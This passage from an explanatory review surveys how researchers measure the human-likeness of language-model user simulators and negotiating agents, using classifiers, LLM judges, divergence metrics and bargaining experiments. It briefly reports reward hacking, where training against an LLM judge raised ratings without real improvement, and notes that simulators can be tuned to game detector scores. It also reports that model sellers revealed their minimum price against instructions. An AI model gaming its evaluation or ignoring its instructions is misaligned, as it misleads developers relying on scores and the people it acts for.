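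A reply can be human-like even if its similarity score is low. A seller who hears "Would you take $70?" might refuse, ask for $80, or change the subject, and any of these replies would be human-like. But an agent that stands in for a particular negotiator has failed if it asks for a price that person wouldn't, even if it uses their slang.

### The same score with a different classifier

Whole conversations give a classifier much more information than single sentences. For *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) collected 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with a chatbot. They compared these with conversations from three user simulators that ran on Google's Gemini models. The first simulator had only a prompt, the second also received examples of similar human conversations, and the third was fine-tuned on the human data.

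Without training, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite distinguished real shoppers from simulated ones with 57% accuracy. After training on labelled conversations, it reached 99%. A simple classifier that only counted words and pairs of words reached 92%, so most simulated shoppers could be identified by their vocabulary alone.

A classifier this accurate isn't much help in choosing between simulators. It gave the three an average score of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the two that used human data were closer to people on most other measures, such as conversation length and how often shoppers rejected a suggestion.

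The score also depends on which machine text the classifier was trained on. When Meshi and colleagues trained one only on the prompted simulator's conversations, it classified 4% of the fine-tuned simulator's conversations as artificial and gave them an average score of 0.96. A developer with only this classifier would have thought the fine-tuned simulator was almost perfectly human. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator's conversations classified 96% of the prompted simulator's as artificial, so the fine-tuned simulator seems to have fewer obvious faults.

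Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, had more success with fine-tuning. They simulated users of a conversational search engine. With a default prompt, the simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a classifier separated the two with an AUC of 0.88. The best prompt reduced this only to 0.84. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B on real messages reduced it to 0.45, and a stronger classifier reached only 0.51.

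This result may differ from that of Meshi and colleagues because the classifiers had less information. They classified single short messages from 82 points in the conversations, while the shopping classifier learned from thousands of whole conversations.

Three people also tried to pick the human in 30 pairs of dialogues. They were right 28 to 30 times against the default simulator, but only 4 to 11 times against the fine-tuned one. Someone guessing at random would be right about 15 times, and would score 4 or lower only about once in 30,000 attempts, so at least one of the three probably noticed a difference and took it for a sign of humanity. This is evidence against Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that people can't tell the fine-tuned simulator from a real user.

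The fine-tuned simulator was still more useful for testing the search engine. In the harder of two test collections, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, the default simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the fine-tuned simulator's. A developer who relied on the default simulator would have missed most of the search engine's failures.

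### Language models as judges

An LLM judge needs no labelled examples, but its verdicts depend heavily on which model is used. *MirrorBench* uses LLM judges to rate how similar a simulated user is to the real one, to pick the more human of the two, or to say whether the simulated user is realistic. When GPT-4o played the user in open-ended chats, its similarity rating ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, depending on the judge. GPT-4o itself gave the highest rating. In the pairwise test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 clearly preferred the simulated user to the real person, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

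The benchmark treats a higher pairwise score as better, even above 50%. However, a judge that regularly prefers the simulated user to a real person can distinguish between them. On two of the four datasets, Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge preferred simulated users played by itself or Gemini 2.5 Pro to real people.

*MirrorBench*'s vocabulary scores avoid this mistake. One counts the different words in each stretch of 50 words. The benchmark subtracts the human average from the simulator's figure and divides by the standard deviation among people. The best score is therefore zero, and a vocabulary can be too rich as well as too poor. A simulator could still score zero on average without varying as much as people do.

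In *MirrorBench*, human annotators and the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated some of the same conversations. The rank correlation between their ratings (1 means the same order, 0 no relation) was 0.61 to 0.70 for similarity and 0.53 to 0.67 for the pairwise choice. This agreement is good enough to spot large differences between simulators, but close rankings could easily change with a different judge.

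Meshi and colleagues had shoppers rate their satisfaction after each task and compared these ratings with an LLM judge's estimates. The rank correlation was only 0.17, by a stricter measure than the one above. Human outsiders who read the conversations did no better, at 0.16. The judge and the outsiders agreed with each other much more, at 0.58. An LLM judge can therefore stand in for an outside observer to some extent, but neither can reliably tell how the person in the conversation felt.

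*MirrorBench* also found a conflict like the one on social media: a simulated user could seem more human while keeping less closely to what the real user wanted. The simulated users normally receive a short description of the real user's goals and behavior. When Claude Sonnet 4 received only a topic of a few words instead, its pairwise score on one dataset rose from 0.62 to 0.84, but its similarity to the real user fell slightly, from 0.21 to 0.19.

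### Good style, wrong outcomes

A simulator can also write like a person and still be a poor test of an assistant. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the same name and compares it with others on customer-service tasks. The paper scores style on features such as length and politeness, where 100 is a perfect match with people. It also measures how far an assistant's success rate with simulated users differs from its rate with real ones, averaged over tasks of different difficulty.

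| Simulator | Style match (higher is better) | Error in success rate (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Osim-8B | 62.1 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7 | 0.469 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 0.188 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 0.208 |
| People compared with people | 87.4 | 0.081 |

Some of the style scores are imprecise, so the order at the top is uncertain. But Qwen3-8B matched human style better than MIMESIS-9B, even though its error in the success rate was nearly seven times as large. MIMESIS-9B's error was about as small as the error between people. An assistant running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users, but in more than 82% when any of the three commercial models in the table played the user.

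MIMESIS's realistic difficulty probably comes from its training. Phan and colleagues trained it on human conversations and on users' reports of what they had been thinking. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits they had found in real conversations, such as keeping a preference secret or adding demands late. A bicycle buyer who agrees on $75 and only then asks for free delivery makes the seller's job harder, however the buyer words the request.

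### When a score becomes the training target

An automatic score relies on features that happened to separate people from models in the past. Training a model to raise the score changes those features in the easiest way, which may not make the model any more like a person. With HAL, the easiest way was to be brief. A simulated bicycle seller could raise its HAL score with shorter messages, lower-case letters and a few typos, while making the same unrealistic concessions as before.

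Training on an LLM judge's ratings has a similar problem. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, cite earlier research in which such training led to reward hacking, where the model raised its rating without achieving what the rating was meant to measure. The training even made real people's replies less probable under the model.

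Kang and colleagues directly check the probability a model gives to people's replies, which requires no judge. If a model has learned how people talk, their replies should be about as predictable to it as its own. Models that had only had their initial training on large amounts of text came close to this. For versions with assistant training, the model's own replies were far more predictable than people's. A model can't do well on this check by repeating a few convincing replies, because it would then give a low probability to everything else that people say. The check requires access to the model's probabilities and covers only one reply at a time. Kang and colleagues note that models without assistant training sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the speaker wanted.

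Using the same judge for training and testing can also inflate a result. Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to supply the rewards when they trained MIMESIS on a suite of 23 simulation tasks and to judge it when they tested it on that suite. On the suite's *MirrorBench* task, MIMESIS-9B scored 74.4 and the best commercial model 56.8. Part of this lead may come from learning what GPT-5.5 scores highly. The success rates in customer service are stronger evidence, because they were compared with those of real users and the training did not directly reward a match.

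Researchers can make a score harder to game. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried further rounds of training against their classifier, updating the classifier after each round so that the simulator could not keep exploiting the same weakness. They also tested the result with a different type of classifier. Pagan and colleagues likewise chose replies with one classifier and tested them with another, which still detected most of them. But all of these classifiers assess text, so a simulated buyer could pass them all and still accept $95 for the bicycle at the first request, when most people would have haggled.

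## Comparing the range of behaviour in people and models

Most tests of human-likeness assess one conversation at a time, so an agent can pass them all and still misrepresent people as a group. If a simulated bicycle buyer always opens at $65, gives a friendly reason and settles at $75, no single transcript will look odd. But across a thousand transcripts, the buyer will never open at $40, walk away or pay the asking price, all of which some real buyers would do.

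Existing tests can easily miss a narrow range of behaviour in a model. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, four annotators read pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This result can't show whether the simulator played many kinds of programmer or one convincing kind repeatedly. To find out, researchers have to compare the range of behaviour in a group of people with the range in a model, which means treating human-likeness as a statistical match across a population.

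### Precision, recall and divergence

A simulated population has low precision if it often does things that people rarely do, such as thanking the seller for every refusal, and low recall if it rarely or never does things that people often do, such as walking away. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measure these failures with two versions of KL divergence.

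Suppose a seller refuses a buyer's first offer. Human buyers raise the offer in 50% of cases, appeal to sympathy in 30% and threaten to leave in 20%. A model does these things in 80%, 15% and 5% of cases. Let *P*(*c*) be the share of people who use tactic *c*, and *Q*(*c*) the model's share. Forward KL divergence adds up one term for each tactic:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × ln(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*))

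= 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.15) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05)

≈ −0.235 + 0.208 + 0.277 = 0.250

Threats are the rarest tactic but contribute the most, because the model makes them only a quarter as often as people do. Forward KL is therefore sensitive to low recall. Backward KL swaps the two distributions, which makes it sensitive to low precision:

KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) = Σ *Q*(*c*) × ln(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)) ≈ 0.376 − 0.104 − 0.069 = 0.203

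If the model never threatens to leave and instead appeals to sympathy in 20% of cases, forward KL is infinite, while backward KL is about 0.29. Backward KL becomes infinite when the model does something that no person in the data did. Researchers avoid infinite values by smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every share.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint *M*, which here is 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125:

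JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*) ≈ ½ (0.049 + 0.059) = 0.054

The Jensen-Shannon divergence captures both kinds of failure. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to ln 2, or about 0.693, for distributions that do not overlap, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Some software instead reports the square root, which is about 0.23 here, and some uses base-2 logarithms, which give 0.078. Figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

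### From conversations to 500 kinds of behaviour

The main experiments on this question involve users of AI assistants, not negotiators. Someone who wants a working script has no reason to bluff or hide a reservation price, so the sizes of the gaps between people and models in these experiments don't apply to bargaining. Researchers can still use the same divergences to compare tactics in disputes.

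Mehri and colleagues started with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats between people and ChatGPT models. They gave each user's goal to a simulator, which then pursued it in a new conversation with an assistant. The comparison had four steps:

1. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation. Four of the six facets were how the user made requests, responded to answers, gave background and communicated. The other two used standard schemes for labelling each message's function, such as informing, rejecting or thanking. The instructions banned words like "Python", so that the descriptions would reflect behaviour and not subject.
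2. An embedding model converted each description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar lists.
3. A clustering program sorted the real and simulated conversations into 500 groups by these numbers. One group might contain users who give curt orders and add requirements one at a time.
4. The researchers calculated the share of real and of simulated conversations in each group, and then the divergences between the two sets of shares.

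For a human baseline, they matched each conversation with one in which a different real user had a similar goal. The divergence between these two sets of people was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. By a rough calculation, two random samples of this size from one population would differ by about 0.025, so the baseline is about as low as it could be.

All 24 simulators were far above it. These are some of their Jensen-Shannon divergences from real users:

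| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| humanlm-opinion (trained simulator) | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b (trained simulator) | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.608 | 0.660 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's divergence was about 9 times the human baseline for coding and 23 times for writing. The two trained simulators did well for models with only 8 billion parameters each. But UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, which also supplied the test conversations, so its lead in writing may partly come from having been trained on them.

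Forward and backward KL were usually similar (0.260 and 0.256 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding, for example), so the simulators both missed some human behaviour and produced behaviour that people did not. The KL figures probably understate the gap between simulators and people. Without smoothing, Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences, but here it is nearly half that sum, so the smoothing must have pulled the distributions much closer together.

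### One agreeable type of user

Many simulators behaved more like each other than like people. Qwen3.5-122B had an average divergence of 0.14 from the other simulators, compared with 0.39 from real users in coding and 0.58 in writing. A developer who switches to another model may therefore get much the same simulated user.

To see what this user was like, Mehri and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that were mostly real or mostly simulated. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced users who rejected solutions, asked for alternatives or pointed out errors. It missed terse users who gave orders and treated the assistant as a tool, and it produced too many who were enthusiastic and grateful and said hello and goodbye.

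Training models to be helpful assistants may be one cause. A version of Qwen3.5-4B without that training had a divergence of 0.557 in writing, against 0.609 for the assistant version, though this is only one pair of models on one task. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that some heavily assistant-trained models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, were among the weakest simulators of retail and airline customers, and it also suggests that their agreeable manner is a reason. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the best simulators in Mehri and colleagues' experiment, so a simulator's ranking depends on the task and the measure.

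Mixing simulators can help if they err in different directions. A second model that uses the three bicycle tactics at rates of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35 is also unlike people, but if a developer picks one of the two models at random for each conversation, the combined rates are exactly the human 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Real simulators don't offset each other's errors this exactly. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence from 0.246 to 0.226 in coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 in writing. In coding, this removed about 9% of the gap above the human baseline. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B behaved similarly, and mixing them gave a worse match than Gemma alone.

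Personas are another way to add variety. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) repeats the coding comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Personas from PersonaHub, a ready-made collection, did not produce a realistic range, and the simulators reverted to similar behaviour. Attributes extracted from real conversations brought every simulator much closer to people.

### How reliable the groups are

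Mehri and colleagues checked the groups by showing 15 annotators sets of three behaviour descriptions, two from one group and one from another. The annotators picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers also tried other embedding models, other clustering methods and between 50 and 2,000 groups. The simulators' ranking by Jensen-Shannon divergence stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.87 or higher.

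These checks support the ranking more strongly than they support the size of the gap. When the researchers embedded the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users. They argue that shared words and subjects hid the differences in behaviour, which is plausible because each simulated user had the same goal as a real one. But the annotators read only the descriptions, so they couldn't catch mistakes made by the model that wrote those descriptions.

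Part of the gap may also come from the assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT models while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The human baseline doesn't reflect this difference, because everyone in it used ChatGPT models. All the real users wrote in English on one public website, which probably attracted many developers.

Simpler statistics avoid some of these problems. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares populations on measures such as words per message, messages per session and the share of messages with questions. It also compares how users' feedback changes after the assistant makes a mistake, and how much of the task information comes from the user. A simulator that volunteers a diagnosis makes the assistant's job too easy, even if its messages are the right length.

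### Matching individuals as well as the crowd

Divergence ignores which person behaved in which way. If a simulator wrote curt messages for every chatty person and chatty messages for an equal number of curt people, its divergence could still be zero. That wouldn't matter for a test that only needs a realistic mix of customers, but it would matter for a simulator meant to stand in for particular people.

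In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulators reproduce the differences between people. They gave nine models from 2024 the first message of a WildChat conversation and the chatbot's reply, and asked them to write the person's next message. They compared the real and simulated messages on 21 measures, such as length, politeness and sentence structure. For length, the score was the correlation between real and simulated message lengths across conversations, which is high if the model writes longer messages when simulating people who wrote longer ones.

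The correlations were low, but when 12 of the researchers tried the same task, they clearly beat the models only on sentence structure. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in predicting a stranger's next message. The models were much worse than people at stopping at the right point. About 62% of the real users left after the chatbot's first reply, but the models continued 87–99% of the time.

In a larger experiment with 100,000 pairs of real and simulated dialogues, three of the models produced messages closer to the real ones when the person already wrote like a language model, with a first message that was long and polite and had few typos. The models adapted little to anyone else, and seeing more of the conversation didn't significantly help.

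In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the simulator much more information about each person. In their experiment, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models about four themes, including a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then played each participant in the same experiment. Its instructions included the participant's demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave.

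Kirk and colleagues embedded the users' messages and measured the distances between the embeddings. Real people varied more from one theme to another than their simulated versions did, and the gap was much larger for variation between users. For each theme, the researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the distances between pairs of real users with those between pairs of simulated users. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It was above 0.90 for every theme, so nearly all pairs of simulated users were more alike than nearly all pairs of real ones. The simulated users were most uniform compared with people when they discussed emotional wellbeing.

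GPT-4o favoured familiar debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people raised some politically sensitive subjects, including abortion. The simulated users often recited details from their profiles, which probably made them seem more individual than they were.

Despite their uniformity, the simulated participants reproduced the real participants' average preferences. After each set of conversations, the participants and their simulated versions ranked the four models. The overall scores from the two sets of rankings had a correlation of 0.98, though this was based on only four models. But the simulated version picked the participant's favourite just 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' separate ratings gave the same favourite as their rankings 69% of the time. A developer could therefore use such a simulation to learn which model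 is most popular, but not which one a particular person would like. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a common but fairly basic method, and that better ones exist.

### Rewarding a simulator for covering the human range

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a method that directly rewards variety. A program writes instructions for ten personas for each task. They change how the simulated user communicates, for example by withholding an order number until the agent asks for it, but not what the user wants. Each persona then talks to an agent, and software reduces the conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and how often the user pushes back. The program's score combines a classifier's estimate of human-likeness with a coverage score:

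coverage = 1 − (*a* + *b*) / (2*d*), or zero if this is negative

Here *a* is the average distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one, so it is large when recall is low. Similarly, *b* is the average distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one, so it is large when precision is low. Dividing by *d*, the average distance between two real conversations, adjusts for how varied people are. A language model rewrites the program for up to 70 rounds to raise the combined score.

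On retail customer-service tasks, the default simulator had a coverage of 0.05. Asking a model for ten varied personas in a single prompt raised it only to 0.10, while the optimised program reached 0.60. Groups of real people scored 0.61, but this comparison favours the program because its groups had ten conversations per task and the human groups had only three. A larger group is more likely to include a close match for any given person. Where the human groups also had ten conversations, they scored higher than the program, with 0.69 against 0.61 on coding tasks and 0.70 against 0.53 on WildChat.

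Annotators also judged the customers individually, and took 80.4% of the simulated ones to be human, compared with 80.0% of real customers and 46.5% of those from the default simulator. The researchers then trained one agent on conversations that included the new personas and another only on conversations with the default simulator. In 239 live chats with people, the first agent succeeded 36.4% of the time and the second 29.5%. If the chats were split about evenly, that difference is only a little more than one standard error. In an analysis that allowed for differences between tasks, the estimated odds of success were about twice as high for the agent trained with the new personas.

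Coverage doesn't measure how common each kind of behaviour is. Ten simulated bicycle buyers could use all three tactics and score well, even if they threatened to leave as often as they raised their offers. The researchers therefore also measured overlap, the share of two distributions that coincides. In the bicycle example, the overlap between the people and the model is 70%. Averaged over the 19 features, the overlap with real customers was 79% for the new personas and 56% for the default simulator. This measure compares one feature at a time, so a simulated population could have the right number of terse users and the right number of polite ones, but too few who are both.

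## How human and model bargaining differ

When people and models negotiate, researchers can compare final prices, the path of offers, the anger each side shows over time, how much the two sides adapt their language to each other, and the mix of tactics. In this section, human-likeness means matching people statistically on such measures.

In most of these experiments, people bargain with people and models bargain with copies of themselves, so the results describe pairs rather than individual negotiators.

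### An argument over a basketball jersey

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on most of these measures at once. The human conversations were 248 role-played disputes from the KODIS collection for which both participants' personality scores were available. In the disputes, a buyer has ordered a Kobe Bryant jersey for a terminally ill nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The seller replies that the listing never promised a particular player. Each has posted an angry review of the other, and they have to settle the refund, the reviews and the apologies.

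They then simulated 250 disputes with each of four models from early 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. One copy of the model played the buyer and another played the seller. Each copy received a personality described in 15 adjectives covering agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The researchers drew these personalities from the human distribution so that a model would not look different from the people only because its characters were, for example, more agreeable.

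Two measures use a program that counts words in ten categories, six related to tactics (such as politeness and power) and four to disputes in general (such as money). A third measures entrainment, the tendency of speakers to pick up each other's language. It pairs each message with the most similar of the partner's next three messages, averages the distances between the paired messages, and adjusts for how similar the messages in that conversation are in general.

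A classifier rates the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and the researchers compare the resulting trajectories by dynamic time warping. Suppose one buyer's anger runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and another's runs 0.9, 0.2, 0.2. A message-by-message comparison finds a difference of 0.7 at the second message. Dynamic time warping can match one message with several, so it pairs high values with high values and low with low, and the distance is zero. Both buyers started very angry and calmed down, but at different speeds. The amount of anger is measured separately by the area under the anger curve, which is roughly the average over the conversation.

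The last measure is the mix of tactics. GPT-4.1 labelled each statement using a scheme that distinguishes appeals to interests ("I need this for my nephew"), rights ("our policy is no refunds") and power ("I'll tell everyone you're a crook"). The scheme also covers proposals, concessions, statements of fact and a few other moves.

For entrainment and the amount of anger, the gap is simply the difference between the human and model averages. For the other measures, it is:

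gap = | average distance between two human conversations − average distance between a human and a model conversation |

The distance is dynamic time warping for anger trajectories and Jensen-Shannon divergence for words and tactics. Zero is the best score.

| Gap from people | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactic-related words | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.179 |
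| Dispute-related words | 0.021 | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.128 |
| Entrainment | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.311 |
| Anger trajectory | 0.195 | 0.465 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.86 |
| Amount of anger | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.367 | 0.286 |
| Mix of tactics | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.018 | 0.127 |

GPT-4.1 was closest to people on both anger measures and on entrainment, where all four models came within 5% of the human average. Claude was by far the closest on tactics. All the models expressed more anger than people did. The human average for anger was 0.286, and the models' gaps from it imply scores of about 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude, which is more than twice the human average.

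Human and model disputes also differed in length and in how they ended. People took 5.5 rounds on average and walked away from 13% of disputes. GPT-4.1 took 6.6 rounds and walked away from 22%, while Gemini took 11.6 and walked away from 53%. Claude never walked away. Kwon and colleagues found that the two sides' final scores differed by an average of 34 points for both people and Claude, but only 14 for Gemini.

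Every gap in the table is statistically significant, including Claude's 0.018, but the tests may overstate the certainty. Comparing 248 human conversations with 250 simulated ones gives 62,000 pairs, which are not independent because each conversation appears in hundreds of them.

### How a one-sided model can score zero

A more serious flaw in the formula for the gap is that it can give a perfect score to a model that never uses a tactic common among people. Suppose half of all people always use tactic A and the other half always use tactic B. Let the distance between two conversations be 0 if the tactics match and 1 if they differ. Two people picked at random differ half the time, so the average distance between people is 0.5. A model that always uses A also differs from half of all people, so the average distance between the model and people is 0.5 too. The gap is therefore zero, even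 though the model never uses tactic B.

Measuring the average distance between the model's own conversations would expose this. It is 0 for the model that always uses A, compared with 0.5 for people. Statisticians combine all three averages in a quantity called the energy distance:

2 × (model to human) − (human to human) − (model to model)

For the one-sided model, this is 1 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. For a model that uses A in half its conversations and B in the other half, it is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should be. Pooling all the conversations and comparing the share of each tactic would also reveal the problem.

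Kwon and colleagues plot the distances within each model only for anger. People's anger trajectories varied more than any model's, with GPT-4.1 and Claude coming closest. Without a similar plot for tactics, Claude's 0.018 is not enough to tell whether Claude covers the human range.

### Similar tactics used at different moments

Some of the missing evidence comes from a follow-up by Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* It uses the same human disputes and the same versions of Claude and Gemini, with GPT-4o mini as the third model, and reports each tactic's overall share. These are the percentages for highly extraverted speakers, and those for other traits are similar.

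| Tactic | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 22.9 | 32.6 | 28.6 | 46.9 |
| Facts | 22.0 | 19.7 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Interests | 12.0 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| Concessions | 8.5 | 15.5 | 15.2 | 10.9 |
| Rights | 7.4 | 4.1 | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| Power | 6.2 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| Procedure | 3.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Optimism about a deal | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
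| Other (thanks, apologies) | 15.2 | 6.3 | 12.4 | 19.5 |

By a rough calculation from these shares, the Jensen-Shannon divergence from people is 0.04 for Claude, 0.06 for GPT-4o mini and 0.12 for Gemini. Claude is therefore also the closest to people in the pooled comparison, but only modestly closer than GPT-4o mini. Claude made far more proposals than people did and nearly twice as many concessions.

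The models also differed from people in when they used each tactic. People usually started by arguing about the facts and turned to interests, proposals and concessions later. The models mostly made proposals from the start and conceded earlier than people did. Of the models, only Claude followed the human order, and only in part.

People and models differed even more in how they replied to the other side. When their partner made a competitive move, meaning an appeal to power or rights, people responded with one of their own 35% of the time, compared with 13% for Claude, 26% for Gemini and 49% for GPT-4o mini. After a non-competitive move, people escalated 23% of the time, Claude 11% and GPT-4o mini 42%. Claude had the most human mix of tactics and used the angriest language in the earlier comparison, but a trainee mediator who practised on it would seldom see that anger lead to retaliation.

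All of these figures depend on GPT-4.1's labels. Human annotators judged 81% of its labels correct on 25 human disputes. They had first tried to label the statements themselves but disagreed too often, so they judged the model's labels instead, which may have made them too willing to accept those labels. The researchers did not check the labels on simulated disputes, where the error rate could be different.

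### Whether a prompted personality works like a real one

In the follow-up, Kwon and colleagues mainly asked whether giving a model a trait changes its bargaining in the same way that the trait changes a person's. For people and for each model, they estimated how nine outcomes varied with the speaker's five traits and the partner's five, controlling for who was the buyer. The outcomes included the final score, acceptance of an offer and the share of competitive tactics.

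A one-unit increase in agreeableness was associated with a final score about 4.4 points lower for GPT-4o mini, 2.5 for Claude and 4.5 for Gemini. Among people, no trait significantly predicted the score. More neurotic people were less likely to accept an offer, and their partners were more likely to accept one, but none of the three models showed this pattern. Extraverted people used more competitive tactics, and so did their partners. GPT-4o mini and Gemini showed the same pattern.

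The difference probably arises because a questionnaire is a weak predictor of how someone will act in one short role-play, whereas a model told it is "very agreeable" has an instruction to follow in every message. The set-up may also have contributed, because the researchers made apologies matter more to agreeable models, based on a pattern in the human data.

The human patterns are also uncertain. With ten traits and nine outcomes, there are 90 possible effects, and four or five would reach significance by chance. Among people, seven did. The two results for neuroticism are probably the same result counted twice, since when one party accepts the final offer, the other does not. And an effect that is significant for a model but not for people may still not differ significantly between them. The study gives good reason not to assume that a prompted personality behaves like a real one, but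 it is weaker evidence about which traits matter in human disputes.

### The path of offers

Unlike the jersey disputes, a house sale has a single price to follow. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used records of people bargaining over a house listed at $240,000. The private valuations were $225,000 for the seller and $235,000 for the buyer, so the surplus was $10,000. Four small OpenAI models then played both sides 100 times each.

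The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *x* is the round and *y* is the offer. The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so a buyer's offers rise from about *d* − *b* to about *d* + *b*. The value of *a* sets how quickly they rise, and *c* shifts the steepest part earlier or later. With *d* = 75, *b* = 10, *a* = 1 and *c* = 3, a bicycle buyer would offer about $65, $67, $75, $83 and $85 in the first five rounds. This buyer holds firm, concedes quickly and then holds firm again. An older type of curve with a single number for its shape can speed up or slow down, but can't do one after the other.

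Two summary figures come from the curve. Burstiness is *a* times *b*, after both have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all the negotiations, and is high when offers move far in a short time. The rescaling depends on the data, so burstiness figures from different studies aren't comparable. The Concession-Rigidity Index, or CRI, is:

CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × *T*)

*T* is the number of rounds, and 1.32/|*a*| is the time between the two sharpest bends in the curve, when most concessions happen. For the bicycle buyer, the CRI is 1 − 1.32/5 = 0.74, so the quick concessions take up about a quarter of the negotiation. A value near 0 is meant to indicate steady concessions throughout.

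| | Median price | Buyer burstiness | Seller burstiness | Buyer CRI | Seller CRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.58 |

People typically split the surplus evenly, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically gave all of it to the buyer, partly because the models playing the seller often revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. When the two sides could exchange only numbers, no median price changed by more than $500, so persuasive language was not the cause.

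Human and model sellers timed their concessions similarly, but human and model buyers did not. The prices are much better evidence than the curves. Each curve has four adjustable numbers, and the average negotiation lasted only five or six rounds, so very different curves could fit the same offers. If a buyer never changes its offer, *b* is zero and any value of *a* fits equally well, which makes the CRI meaningless. Shah and colleagues elsewhere describe the CRI as the share of turns in which an agent refuses to concede, which would give that buyer a score of 1. GPT-4.1-mini's 0.01 as a buyer could therefore mean that it conceded steadily or that it hardly moved.

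The researchers also changed each side's bargaining power. In one version the seller had to sell during a recession, and in another the buyer had a growing family and no other house in view. GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five of them. When the buyer had a strong position or the seller had a weak one, o4-mini agreed to $235,000, the worst possible price for the buyer. No people negotiated under these conditions, so it is unclear how much they would have adjusted. The instructions also gave buyers a target of $225,000, which may explain why some models kept returning to it.

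People and models also used different tactics. Active listening and questions about the other side's concerns made up 30% of people's tactics but less than 5% of any model's. Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but results from four small models from one company are weak evidence for that.

### Equal gains from different trades

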